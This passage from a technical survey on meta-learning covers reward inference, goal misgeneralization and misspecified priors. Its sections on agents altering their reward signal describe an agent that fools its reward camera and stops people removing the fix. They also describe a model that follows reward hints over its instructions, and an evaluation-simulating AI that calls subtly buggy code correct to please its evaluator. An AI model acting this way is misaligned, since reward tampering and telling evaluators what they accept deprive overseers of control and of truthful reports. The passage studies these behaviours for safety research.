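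This is inner misalignment in Leike's sense. The same failure could affect a language model that learns to play a new board game in every trial from a description of the rules. If people invent a game and describe it in an unfamiliar way, the model may misunderstand how to win and then plan skilfully for the wrong result. Leike adds that the model could bring this about itself, for instance if its toxic language drove away some users and the remaining ones preferred other kinds of games. (The proposed remedy is to retrain the model on the new tasks with a reward function that its developers trust.)

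The rewardless bandit shows that a learner's goal can be partly stored and partly inferred. The network internalizes $f$, in Hubinger and colleagues' terms, while the lever that best satisfies $f$ changes from machine to machine. The inferred-reward and outer-return views describe this network equally well, because under both it chooses levers by its approximation of $f$, and it has no signal to collect for its own sake.

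Leike's definition is harder to apply when nobody knows whether the network represents a reward function. A network with the fixed response "stay with the lever that gives larger numbers" would also settle on the right lever. An observer could describe it as having the wrong reward function or none.

### Language models that receive scores as text

Prompts for language-model agents often list earlier attempts at a task with a reward score for each. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested how much these scores matter. They compared models given true scores, reversed scores that made the best attempts look worst, random scores, and no scores. The tasks came from two sets of programming problems and a text-based simulation of school science experiments.

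In one experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B tried each task repeatedly, with later prompts drawing from a memory that stored every attempt. It did better with this memory than without it, and the improvement was nearly the same in all four conditions. On the programming problems, flipped scores led to slightly worse results than true scores, but still much better results than having no memory.

Kwon and colleagues then kept the attempts fixed and varied only the scores. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming set, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. The record with true scores brought no improvement in 213 pairs. It helped in another 133, but random or flipped scores worked at least as well. True scores beat both alternatives in only 14 pairs, or 3.9 percent.

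The count of 14 is less informative than it looks because the definition counts ties as evidence that the scores didn't matter. If scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores would beat both alternatives in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 49. The much lower count suggests that ties were common, probably because some problems were easy enough for a model to solve under every condition.

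A more direct measurement used only Qwen-3.5-9B. Adding the worst attempt to the prompt without any scores raised the average per-token log probability of the model producing that attempt again by 0.416. The increase was 0.360 with the attempt's true low score attached and 0.474 with a false high score. The score therefore shifted the effect in the direction reinforcement learning would predict, but by at most 0.058, or about 14 percent of the effect of including the attempt without scores. The difference between the true and false scores was 0.114, or 27 percent of that effect.

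Moving the best attempt to the end of the record had a larger effect, raising the share of outputs that repeated it from 3.0 to 13.2 percent. Labelling every attempt a failure or adding an instruction to try something different barely reduced repetition. Shuffling parts of the recorded attempts did little harm to performance, but using attempts from a different task lowered it.

Nobody had meta-trained these models on lists of attempts and scores, so the results do not show what a network trained to use such scores would do. Kwon and colleagues explicitly exclude models trained for in-context reinforcement learning from their conclusions. Wang and colleagues' bandit network, which had such training, played at chance level without its reward input. One possible reason for the difference, based on the theory of learned priors, is that a language model's training text may contain many lists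 of examples that continue in the same style and few in which a number after each example determines what comes next.

Other language-model experiments found a larger role for reward. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that models did worse when the rewards in the prompt were all zero or missing. It measured the best result so far, which favours a model that keeps finding new solutions, while Kwon and colleagues measured the average result of each attempt.

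Further training can also change how a model responds to information about reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes prompts in which a hint about what would earn reward conflicts with a direct instruction. The model followed the hint more often as capabilities-focused reinforcement learning went on. It also did so when the prompt used related words such as "score" and "grade", but not when the prompt called the quantity a cost or a loss. It sometimes followed the hint even after explicit warnings that doing so would be misaligned. The model had not been meta-trained on this format either, but the result shows that a trained system can choose a stated reward over following its instructions.

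### Agents that alter their own signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent may interfere with its reward signal. Suppose a camera reads the meter on a gambling machine and sends the number to the agent as its reward. The rewards so far fit both the distal hypothesis, that reward depends on the payouts, and the proximal hypothesis, that it depends on what the camera sees. The agent can test these by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward rises, the proximal hypothesis is correct, and the agent can get the most reward by keeping the card in place and stopping anyone from removing it.

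The argument rests on six assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, and it must rationally weigh what it gains and loses by learning. It must not start with a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis, and it must lose little by testing that hypothesis. With enough possible actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, which would include control over its own reward. It can also probably beat weaker agents, such as the people trying to stop it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave none for growing food.

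The experiment with the card can only show that the number depends on what the camera sees. It is less clear what the agent should conclude from this. An agent that defines success as whatever the signal measures will conclude that success depends on what the camera sees, while one that wants payouts will conclude that the camera is easy to fool and that its readings are useless while the card is there. The argument therefore works only if the agent treats the signal as defining its goal, and the views disagree about whether it does.

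If the training tasks include opportunities to fool the camera, the outer loop determines whether a meta-trained learner does so. Training reinforces holding up the card if the camera's number also trains the weights, because the card then brings a high training reward. It discourages holding up the card if the designer counts real payouts instead. If no training task offers such an opportunity, an agent that would fool the camera earns the same training return as one that would not.

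The assumption about bias looks weak for a learner trained only on simple tasks. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever played chess may strongly favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning. The same may be true of a bandit player whose training tasks contain no cameras. But Cohen expects economically useful agents to model the real world, including the equipment that delivers their rewards. Cohen also regards firmly dismissing the proximal hypothesis as a kind of dogmatism that would make an agent less capable in general.

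Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target, which challenges the idea that a trained agent seeks reward at all. Cohen replies with what amounts to an example of meta-learning, in which an agent must play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to use early rewards to learn what counts as success in the current game and then pursue it, which Cohen regards as deliberately optimizing reward. The example convincingly shows that the agent must learn from reward, but not that it would prefer a tampered score to winning, because in ordinary games a higher score always comes with better play.

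Critics add that an agent can learn what causes reward without wanting reward. A monk may understand that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it because it would change the monk's values. Cohen answers that the deeper motive makes no difference if the agent tries to maximize reward in practice. But the motive matters when the agent can alter the signal, since only some motives favour doing so. According to Turner's essay, an agent might seize the reward button for a different reason, to prevent anyone from using it to change the agent's values.

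The assumption that tests sacrifice little reward depends on the agent's horizon, as in the three-lever machine example. An agent with only a few steps left gains little from learning how its reward signal works. Cohen accepts that short horizons and keeping the agent close to imitating people both weaken the argument, but expects many developers to want agents that plan over long periods.

### Learning to satisfy the evaluator

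A reward signal can mislead without any tampering if the evaluator makes mistakes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study this problem in AI systems that answer questions about things their developers cannot observe. In one example, an engineer judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an AI earns reward when its answer matches the engineer's judgement. The developers want an honest AI, one that gives the answer it considers most probable. But the reward is equally compatible with an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer it expects the engineer to accept.

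In one of the two cases Friedl and colleagues consider, the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict. Every robustly capable agent, meaning one that is optimal by the training reward under every distribution of situations considered, is then an evaluation simulator. The meter example shows why. When one meter in ten is reversed and the readings train the weights, trusting the meter earns 19.5 per trial and testing it earns 16.8, so a learner that seeks real payouts scores lower than one that follows the readings.

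In the other case, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some in situations outside it. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers and earn the same reward throughout training. If the training strategy does not favor any of the agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce either one, even though the feedback was perfect. When new code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest AI reports the bugs it detects, while the evaluation simulator calls the code correct.

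The theorem shows what may happen but gives no probability for it. It also assumes that the training strategy does not favour any agent over equally capable ones, whereas real training favours some networks over others, as Mallen and Shlegeris argue. This bias could help or harm honesty, depending on whether a model of the evaluator is simpler to learn than a direct report of the AI's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and they treat an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for every change in the environment. A network with a fixed prior may have no sensible policy for many of those changes.

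### How each view fares

The inferred-reward view best fits the networks trained on corrupted rewards. They learned to ignore false readings but did poorly on faults unlike those in their training, as a learner with a limited prior over faults would. However, the view must also include the learner's standard for what counts as evidence of a task's reward, since the learner can't infer the reward without one. The rewardless bandit and the evaluator theorem both show how training can leave that standard wrong without lowering the training score.

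The outer-return view's prediction depends largely on whether the outer loop counted the readings or the payouts when the signal was wrong. If it counted the readings, successful training produces a network that maximizes them, and the theorem about predictable mistakes applies. If it counted the payouts, the view predicts the same behaviour as the inferred-reward view. None of the experiments with meta-trained networks shows a network pursuing a signal despite good evidence that it was false. The language model that followed reward hints against its instructions comes closest, but the hints described what would earn reward, and nothing in the prompt gave the model reason to doubt them.

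The language models that copied earlier attempts almost regardless of their scores behaved as we would expect if the inner learner had no stable objective. Their apparent learning from reward was mostly repetition of whatever the prompt contained. Meta-trained bandit players cannot work that way, because repeating past actions without regard to payouts would leave them at chance. They could still rely on fixed responses to particular patterns of reward, which would carry over to an altered signal whenever it resembled one from training.

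## What the learner does on tasks unlike those it was trained on

Even with an accurate reward signal, a learner can go wrong if its prior gives zero probability to the task it faces. An ideal Bayesian learner divides its belief among the tasks it considers possible, and over a long trial that belief tends to settle on whichever task best fits the data. If the learner also chooses which data to collect, a false belief can lead it to gather evidence that sustains that belief.

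### Locking onto the worse lever

Suppose training uses the earlier left and right machines equally often, but the better lever now pays 90 percent of the time and the worse one 10 percent.

A payout from the left lever is nine times as probable on a left machine as on a right one, and so is a loss on the right lever. A loss on the left or a payout on the right favours a right machine by the same factor. The learner therefore only has to keep a score:

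$$k=(\text{left payouts}+\text{right losses})-(\text{left losses}+\text{right payouts})$$

The odds of a left machine are $9^k$ to 1. Both levers are equally informative, because each moves the score up or down by one with the same probabilities, so the learner never has a reason to pull the less promising one. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to pull left when $k$ is positive and right when it is negative. At $k=0$ the levers look equally good, and we can assume the learner chooses each with equal probability.

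The learner eventually stops making mistakes on the training machines. On a left machine, the score rises with probability 0.9 at every pull, whichever lever the learner chooses, so at some point it becomes positive and stays positive.

Now suppose the learner gets a machine whose left lever always pays and whose right lever pays 60 percent of the time. If it first pulls left, or first pulls right and loses, the score goes to 1 and the learner pulls left from then on, because that lever never fails. If it first pulls right and wins, the score drops to −1 and the learner pulls right again.

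While the score is negative, it falls with probability 0.6 and rises with probability 0.4. This is a random walk that drifts away from zero. Let $q$ be the probability that a walk starting at −1 ever returns to 0. It either rises at once or falls to −2 and then has to climb two steps, each with probability $q$:

$$q=0.4+0.6\,q^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and for a walk that drifts away the smaller one applies. From −1, the learner therefore has a one-in-three chance of never returning to zero. Let $x$ be the probability that a learner at zero eventually locks onto the right lever. To do so, it must choose the right lever, win, and then either never return or return and lock on later:

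$$x=\tfrac12\cdot 0.6\cdot\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23x\right)=0.1+0.2x$$

This gives $x=1/8$, so in one trial in eight the learner ends up pulling the worse lever forever, increasingly confident that it is playing a right machine. It does so even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly and follows the best possible policy for its training tasks.

More generally, if the left lever always gives a reward and the right lever gives one with probability $w$ above one half, the chance of locking onto the right lever is $(2w-1)/(1+w)$. This is one in three when $w=0.8$. When $w$ is one half or less, the chance is zero because the score always climbs back.

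### Evidence that the learner chooses for itself

Berk proved in 1966 that if none of the possibilities a Bayesian considers is true, the Bayesian's belief concentrates on those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For the test machine, these divergences depend on which lever produces the data. The table gives them in natural-log units per pull, and smaller numbers mean a better fit.

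| Lever pulled | Fit of "left machine" | Fit of "right machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Right | 0.75 | 0.31 |

If the learner had to pull both levers equally often, "left machine" would fit the data better overall, and the learner would identify the better lever. But a learner that pulls only the right lever collects data that "right machine" fits better.

Economists have studied people in this position, such as a shopkeeper who assumes a straight demand curve when the real one bends. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) define an equilibrium in which the agent's strategy is optimal given its belief, and the agent believes only in the possibilities that best fit the data its strategy produces. On the test machine, always pulling left while believing in a left machine meets both conditions, as does always pulling right while believing in a right machine. Esponda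 and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) work out which of these states an agent can reach in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*. Their agent acts in continuous time and considers two hypotheses, both false. Suppose it is nearly certain of one hypothesis and takes the action that is best under it. The agent can settle on that hypothesis and action if the action's true average payoff is closer to this hypothesis's prediction than to the other's. If the payoff is closer to the other prediction, the evidence moves the agent's belief away from the hypothesis.

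Whether the learner settles on a lever depends on whether either one pays more than half the time. If both do, the learner can lock onto either. If only one does, the learner ends up on that lever, which is the better one. If both pay less than half the time, it never settles. For example, if the left lever pays 40 percent of the time and the right pays 30 percent, each left pull lowers the score by 0.2 on average and each right pull raises it by 0.4. The learner therefore pulls the better lever two thirds of the time, however long the trial.

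A longer horizon wouldn't prevent the lock-in, since the learner believes it can learn just as much from the lever it is already pulling. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a more patient learner does worse. A seller can set a low, middle or high price. Under one hypothesis the high price earns 1 and the low price −3, under the other it is the reverse, and the middle price earns 0 under both. In fact the middle price earns −0.3 and the other two earn −1.3. Whenever the seller becomes confident that the high price is best, it charges that price and earns −1.3. This is closer to −3 than to 1, so the seller's belief shifts towards the low price, where the same thing happens in reverse. An impatient seller eventually settles on the middle price, which provides no information about the hypotheses. A sufficiently patient one always expects further experiments to be worthwhile, so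 it alternates between the two worst prices forever.

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) later narrowed the possible long-run outcomes to a stricter class of Esponda and Pouzo's equilibria.

### When a little prior probability is enough

If the true task has even a tiny prior probability, a learner with enough time can usually recover. Suppose one training machine in a thousand had been identical to the test machine. Each time the learner pulls the right lever, the odds of the true description against "right machine" grow by a factor of about 1.4. They start at about 1 to 500, and the left lever becomes the better immediate bet once they reach 2 to 1. This takes a little over 20 pulls, or fewer if the learner also values the information from trying the left lever. In a trial of 10 pulls, the rare training example would hardly help.

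Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, point out that short trials are typical of meta-learning. A news site, for instance, may be able to make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves. They bound the cost of a wrong prior for a Thompson sampler, the kind of learner that results from imitating an expert. Let $P$ be the distribution that the tasks really come from, $P'$ the learner's prior, and $H$ the number of steps in a trial. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the wrong prior costs at most

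$$2H^2\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P')$$

in expected return. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tasks. The horizon enters twice because a wrong prior can cause a wrong action at any of $H$ steps, and a wrong action can affect all the steps after it. With a distance of 0.001, the limit is 0.2 payouts in a trial of 10 pulls and 20 payouts in a trial of 100.

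Simchowitz and colleagues show that the squared horizon is unavoidable in the worst case. For a test task entirely outside the support, the distance is 1 and the bound exceeds the most the learner could earn, so the theorem does not rule out lock-in. The bound also does not cover every Bayesian learner. For example, a learner that always pulls a certain lever if its prior gives that lever any chance of being best could behave completely differently after a tiny change in the prior.

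### How far trained networks follow the ideal

Calculations about an ideal learner apply to a network only as far as it behaves like one. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether Transformers do so when trained by the method of Lee and colleagues to predict the best lever from a record of earlier pulls. Under ideal training, such a network becomes a Thompson sampler, whose choices should meet two conditions.

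In the simplest bandits, the sufficient statistics are the number of pulls and the total reward for each lever. The researchers sorted the entries of each record by reward, or replaced each lever's individual rewards with others that had roughly the same average. If only the sufficient statistics matter, neither change should affect the network's choices.

The other condition is that the network's action probabilities should not change in a predictable direction. If it now pulls a lever with probability 0.3, then its later probability of pulling that lever, averaged over many continuations of the trial that it generates itself, should still be 0.3. The original networks predict only actions, so Chen, Du and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards and can generate such continuations.

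All three designs failed every test of the first condition, whether the bandits had normally distributed payouts, win-or-lose payouts, or levers that share features. One variant failed every test of the second condition, and the other failed all but two. Sorting the record did not affect a network rebuilt so that it had to ignore the record's order, but that network still failed the other tests. Some of the networks nevertheless earned about as much as Thompson sampling.

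With 5,000 samples in each test, even a slight departure from the ideal is highly statistically significant, so these failures show little about how large the departures are. Small departures could still matter on an unfamiliar task. In the lock-in example, the outcome depends on the first few choices, and a network that gives too much weight to recent losses would escape the worse lever more often than the ideal learner.

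A network can also acquire a preference that the optimal policy for its training tasks lacks. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a choice between two actions in two contexts. The actions give rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 in the first context, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. The agent knows which context it is in, so the best policy is to take the action with the higher reward in each, however common each context is. But if the first context occurs 90% of the time, an agent that always takes the first action gets an average reward of 0.58, only 0.02 less than the best policy. *Connect the Dots* proves that a standard policy-gradient method learns the best policy if the two contexts are sufficiently balanced in frequency. Otherwise, it acquires a general preference for the more often rewarded action and does poorly when the distribution shifts. For example, always taking the first action would give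 an average reward of 0.42 if the proportions were reversed.

Departures from the ideal can also help. For example, Goddard and colleagues' regression networks succeeded in directions that were excluded from their training.

### Losing a skill or pursuing something else

A low score on a new task may mean that the agent has lost its skill, or that it is using it for something other than the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated the second failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents without memory on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. An agent that had lost its skill would have died or got stuck. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training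 levels greatly reduced the problem.

In another of their games, agents had to collect keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that an agent with the wrong goal can earn nearly the highest return in training when situations that would expose that goal are rare.

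Watching an agent may not reveal which cue it relies on. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, studied two recurrent agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor matched the side of the pill, while agent B trained on all four combinations. The researchers first watched both agents in mazes where floor and pill matched. They then set the pill's location independently of the floor, and finally set the floor independently of the pill. The table shows how often each agent went to the indicated side, with the left arm's figure first in each cell and the right arm's second.

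| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pill, floor and pill matched | 99.6%, 98.7% | 99.6%, 99.6% |
| Side of the pill, pill moved independently | 53.6%, 47.3% | 99.6%, 99.6% |
| Side that the floor used to indicate | 99.6%, 98.7% | 51.5%, 49.7% |

As long as the floor and pill matched, the two agents were almost indistinguishable. Once the pill moved independently of the floor, agent A found it about half the time, as expected if it followed the floor and ignored the pill. It could still get through the maze. Déletang and colleagues caution that moving the pill reveals the problem but not its cause. They identified the floor as the cue because they had thought to test it, and thinking of the right test may be harder in a more complex environment.

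Agent A may have learned the goal of going where the floor points, or it may be seeking the pill and relying on the floor to locate it, since its training gave it no reason to check whether the floor was right.

The behavior of the learner that locks onto the worse lever is ambiguous in the same way. An observer who saw it pull the right lever a thousand times might conclude that it wants to pull the right lever, when by construction it is maximizing expected payouts under a false belief. Langosco and colleagues roughly equate an agent's capabilities with its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal with its understanding of the reward. This distinction is harder to draw for a meta-trained learner because it has to infer each task's reward function. If its goal is taken to be the reward it infers, a mistaken inference makes it pursue the wrong reward even though its way of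 finding goals hasn't changed.

### Predicting which goal an agent acquires

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goal training produces when several fit the training data equally well. They trained 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some then trained on a second object. With three colours and four shapes, this gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. The other 190 agents trained with a distractor object that had no effect on reward.

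The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some in a new colour and two new shapes, and ran 100 episodes per pair. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training, so their choices could have been erratic.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, so that the difference between two scores determined the probability of choosing one object over the other. For the 108 agents trained without distractors, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. This counts against the idea that behaviour outside the training distribution consists of unrelated habits. But it doesn't show that the agents compare objects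 by an internal objective, because a network that steers towards whatever most resembles its training object would also choose consistently.

An agent's preferences were largely predictable from which features of the object the network picked up easily and what the agent had learned earlier. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

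Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and each stage of training raises the features of the rewarded object until their sum reaches a fixed target. In the simplest case, all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero. Suppose an agent trains on red crosses and then on red diamonds, with the target set to 1:

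| After training on | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Then red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second stage, red already accounts for half the target, so training splits the other half between red and diamond. A red diamond ends up with a value of 1 and a red cross with 1.25. By this calculation, the agent would prefer the red cross from its first stage to the red diamond it trained on last.

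In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

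The study used one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. The preference for shape probably reflects the convolutional networks that processed the images. The agents also learned during training which object was rewarded and did not have to infer it within an episode, so the results are about goals stored in the weights. They are relevant to meta-learning because the outer loop can also give a network preferences that depend on its training history as well as on the task distribution.

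### Learners that adapt, on shifted tasks

Tests of meta-trained agents on new task distributions often report only the reward the agents earned. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trains simulated robots on the lower part of a range of target speeds or directions and tests them on the higher part. Its method earns more reward than the alternatives. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that agents do nearly as well as usual on new tasks that lie between training tasks, but their performance drops more on tasks beyond the training range.

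Such scores do not distinguish a lost skill from a changed goal. If the target speed is higher than any in training, a robot might stumble, or it might run smoothly at the fastest speed it was trained for. Both would lower its reward. Recording the robot's actual speed would help distinguish the two cases, although a robot that ran smoothly but too slowly might have misjudged the target or been unable to run faster.

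*In-Context Curiosity* (2025) reports that Transformers trained to predict a bandit's best lever from biased data pick up accidental correlations, and that they do well on bandits like those in training but fail on bandits from a different distribution.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-lever bandits lasting 50 pulls. At each step, the prompt listed how often the model had pulled each lever and that lever's average reward. Some models were trained on reward from the levers, and others to imitate the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm. The researchers then tested the models for 300 pulls and on a different family of bandits. The larger models mostly performed comparably to standard algorithms, even in the longer trials and on the unfamiliar bandits.

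A model that had learned from worked examples of UCB calculations, all with rewards of 0 or 1, clearly lost skill when some rewards were negative. It made systematic arithmetic errors and then often disregarded its own calculations.

Another failure resembled lock-in. UCB adds a bonus to the average reward of each lever, which makes it return to levers it has neglected. One model received reward for matching UCB's choices and usually described a slightly different rule in its written reasoning. For a lever with $n$ pulls so far at step $t$, the two bonuses are

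$$\text{UCB: }\;0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{model: }\;0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log(n+1)}{n}}$$

UCB's bonus for a lever it has tried twice grows from 0.70 at pull 50 to 0.84 at pull 300. The model's stays at 0.37, so a good lever that starts badly may never be tried again. By halfway through the longer trials, this model had permanently stopped pulling the best lever in 6 of 64 trials, compared with 3 for UCB and none for the model before training. These counts are too small to show a reliable difference from UCB, and the trained model's average reward was slightly higher. Unlike the mistake of the ideal learner with the wrong prior, the model's mistake occurred on the same kind of bandit as in training. Neither failure suggests that the model had any objective other than reward or agreement with UCB.

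Longer trials can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong priority. In a grid world from Shah and colleagues, agents collect apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are valuable then. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes even after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. These agents could see the whole grid, so they did not have to infer a hidden task.

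The agent that followed a misleading partner from sphere to sphere had to infer the correct order of the spheres, because it changed with every episode. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near one edge of the map, doing nothing coherent. With the misleading partner, it kept its skill but did far worse than an agent that acted at random, which usually earned a reward of 0 or 1.

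This is the clearest case of an adaptive learner competently doing the wrong thing, but it does not show what goal the agent was pursuing. In training, every partner knew the correct order, so a Bayesian learner with that prior would treat the partner's route as certainly correct. Such a prior gives zero probability to a penalty for following the partner, so Bayes' rule does not define how to update after one. The agent may have been seeking reward while trusting its partner completely, or it may have learned to follow the partner as a goal in itself. Its training also included an extra loss for predicting the partner's position, which did not reward following but may have made the partner especially prominent in the network's memory.

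## What agreement on training tasks guarantees about alignment

The learner that kept choosing the worse lever agreed with the Bayes-optimal agent on every history that its training machines could produce. That agreement guaranteed the highest possible average return on machines from the training distribution. How much of this guarantee holds for other tasks depends on how they relate to the training tasks.

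### The same tasks in new proportions

If new tasks come from the training distribution, expected return carries over unchanged, because it is the same average. Suppose instead that the tasks stay the same but their proportions change. Write $G_M$ for the learner's regret in task $M$, measured against the best policy for that task, $P(M)$ for the training probability and $Q(M)$ for the new one. If no task becomes more than $k$ times as probable, then $Q(M)\le kP(M)$. Since regret is never negative,

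$$\sum_M Q(M)\,G_M\;\le\;\sum_M kP(M)\,G_M\;=\;k\sum_M P(M)\,G_M$$

Average regret therefore grows at most $k$-fold.

Even on its training tasks, a Bayes-optimal learner has some regret for $k$ to multiply, because it must explore, unlike the best policy for each task. In the two-pull game with lever A at 0.55 and lever B drawn uniformly, a player who knew B's payoff probability would average 1.30 payouts. The Bayes-optimal learner averages 1.11, so its regret is 0.19. If B's payoff probability instead always comes from the lowest third of the range, the density there triples, so $k=3$ and the bound on regret is 0.58. The learner's actual regret is 0.44. A learner trained on the new machines would have no regret, because it would never try B.

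Regret can reach the bound. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives an example with a single choice and two equally probable tasks. One task pays 1 for going left and nothing for going right, and the other does the reverse. Always going left and always going right are both Bayes-optimal, with an average regret of 1/2. If every new task pays for going left, then $k=2$. The learner that goes left now has no regret, and the one that goes right has a regret of 1, the most the bound allows. So even two exactly Bayes-optimal learners can perform very differently on tasks from the training support.

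A predictor's loss grows much more slowly. The argument that bounded the extra log loss from a small prior probability also applies here, so the extra loss is at most $\log_2 k$ bits over the whole trial, or 6.6 bits for $k=100$.

### What approximate training gives away

Trained networks only come close to the optimum, and a small average error can conceal a large error on a rare task. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work this out for predictors. Let $\eta$ be the network's expected log loss in excess of the ideal mixture's, in bits per sequence. They measure error by the squared differences between true and forecast probabilities, added up over the sequence. Averaged over the training tasks, approximation raises this error by at most $0.69\,\eta$. On a single task with training probability $w$, however, the guarantee is only that the total error is at most

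$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The logarithm reflects the cost of finding out which task it is, which an exact Bayesian predictor also pays. The other term comes from approximation. With $\eta=0.01$, the two terms are:

| Training probability of the task | Finding out the task | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20 | 10,486 |

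The guarantee needs its approximation term, as a bad case constructed by Li and Teng shows. They choose an opening sequence that is rare in training overall but certain in one task, then replace the next $N$ forecasts with 50/50 forecasts. If the opening has probability 0.001 and $N = 10$, this raises the expected training loss by at most 0.01 bits, but it adds 5 to the squared error in the rare task, where every symbol is certain.

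For a change in proportions, they combine both costs. The approximate predictor's average error exceeds that of the ideal predictor for the new proportions by at most

$$\ln 2\,\Big(\sqrt{\log_2 k}+\sqrt{k\eta}\Big)^2$$

With $k=100$, this is 4.6 for an exact predictor and 8.9 for one with $\eta=0.01$.

Suwandi extends the analysis to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. For these agents, the rarity of a task can multiply with the rarity of an action. Suppose a task makes up 1 percent of training trials, and the agent takes a certain action in 1 percent of trials during training. Histories that contain the action and reveal the task then occur in about one trial in 10,000, so errors on them hardly affect the training loss. But if the deployed agent always takes that action, it meets such a history every time it faces the task. When the history doesn't yet reveal the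 task, only the rarity of the action matters.

### Outside the support

No finite $k$ covers a task that training excluded. For any learner, we can define another that responds identically to every history the first can reach on the training tasks and arbitrarily to all other histories. Both earn the same training return, and further testing on the same tasks cannot distinguish them.

Suppose two learners agree on every training task, where all payouts were 0 or 1, and then a new machine's first payout is 5. One learner may continue to play well, while the other spends the rest of the trial pulling a lever that loses 1,000 each time. The difference between their total payouts grows with the stakes and the length of the trial, and the training record doesn't limit either of these.

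If rewards are bounded and unfamiliar histories are rare, the two learners' expected returns can differ only by a limited amount. The learners act identically until the first unfamiliar history, so if a fraction $q$ of trials contains one, and no two trials can differ in return by more than $B$, their expected returns differ by at most $qB$. With $q=0.01$ and 100 pulls that each pay 0 or 1, this bound is one payout per trial. If a single trial can lose a million, the bound is 10,000. Suwandi proves a similar bound for approximate models, with an added term that shrinks with the training error.

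Unfamiliar histories can also arise in a familiar task. In another of Suwandi's examples, a safe action gives a reward half the time and an alternative gives one 90 percent of the time. The agent plans with a model whose training data contain only the safe action. The model can predict those data perfectly and still assign the alternative a 10 percent chance of reward. The agent therefore stays with the safe action and receives 0.4 less reward per choice, on average, than the alternative would give. A learner that maximized return would have found the alternative, but training can stop short of that maximum, as it did for the networks of Lange and Sprekeler that never explored.

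### A proxy that training accepts

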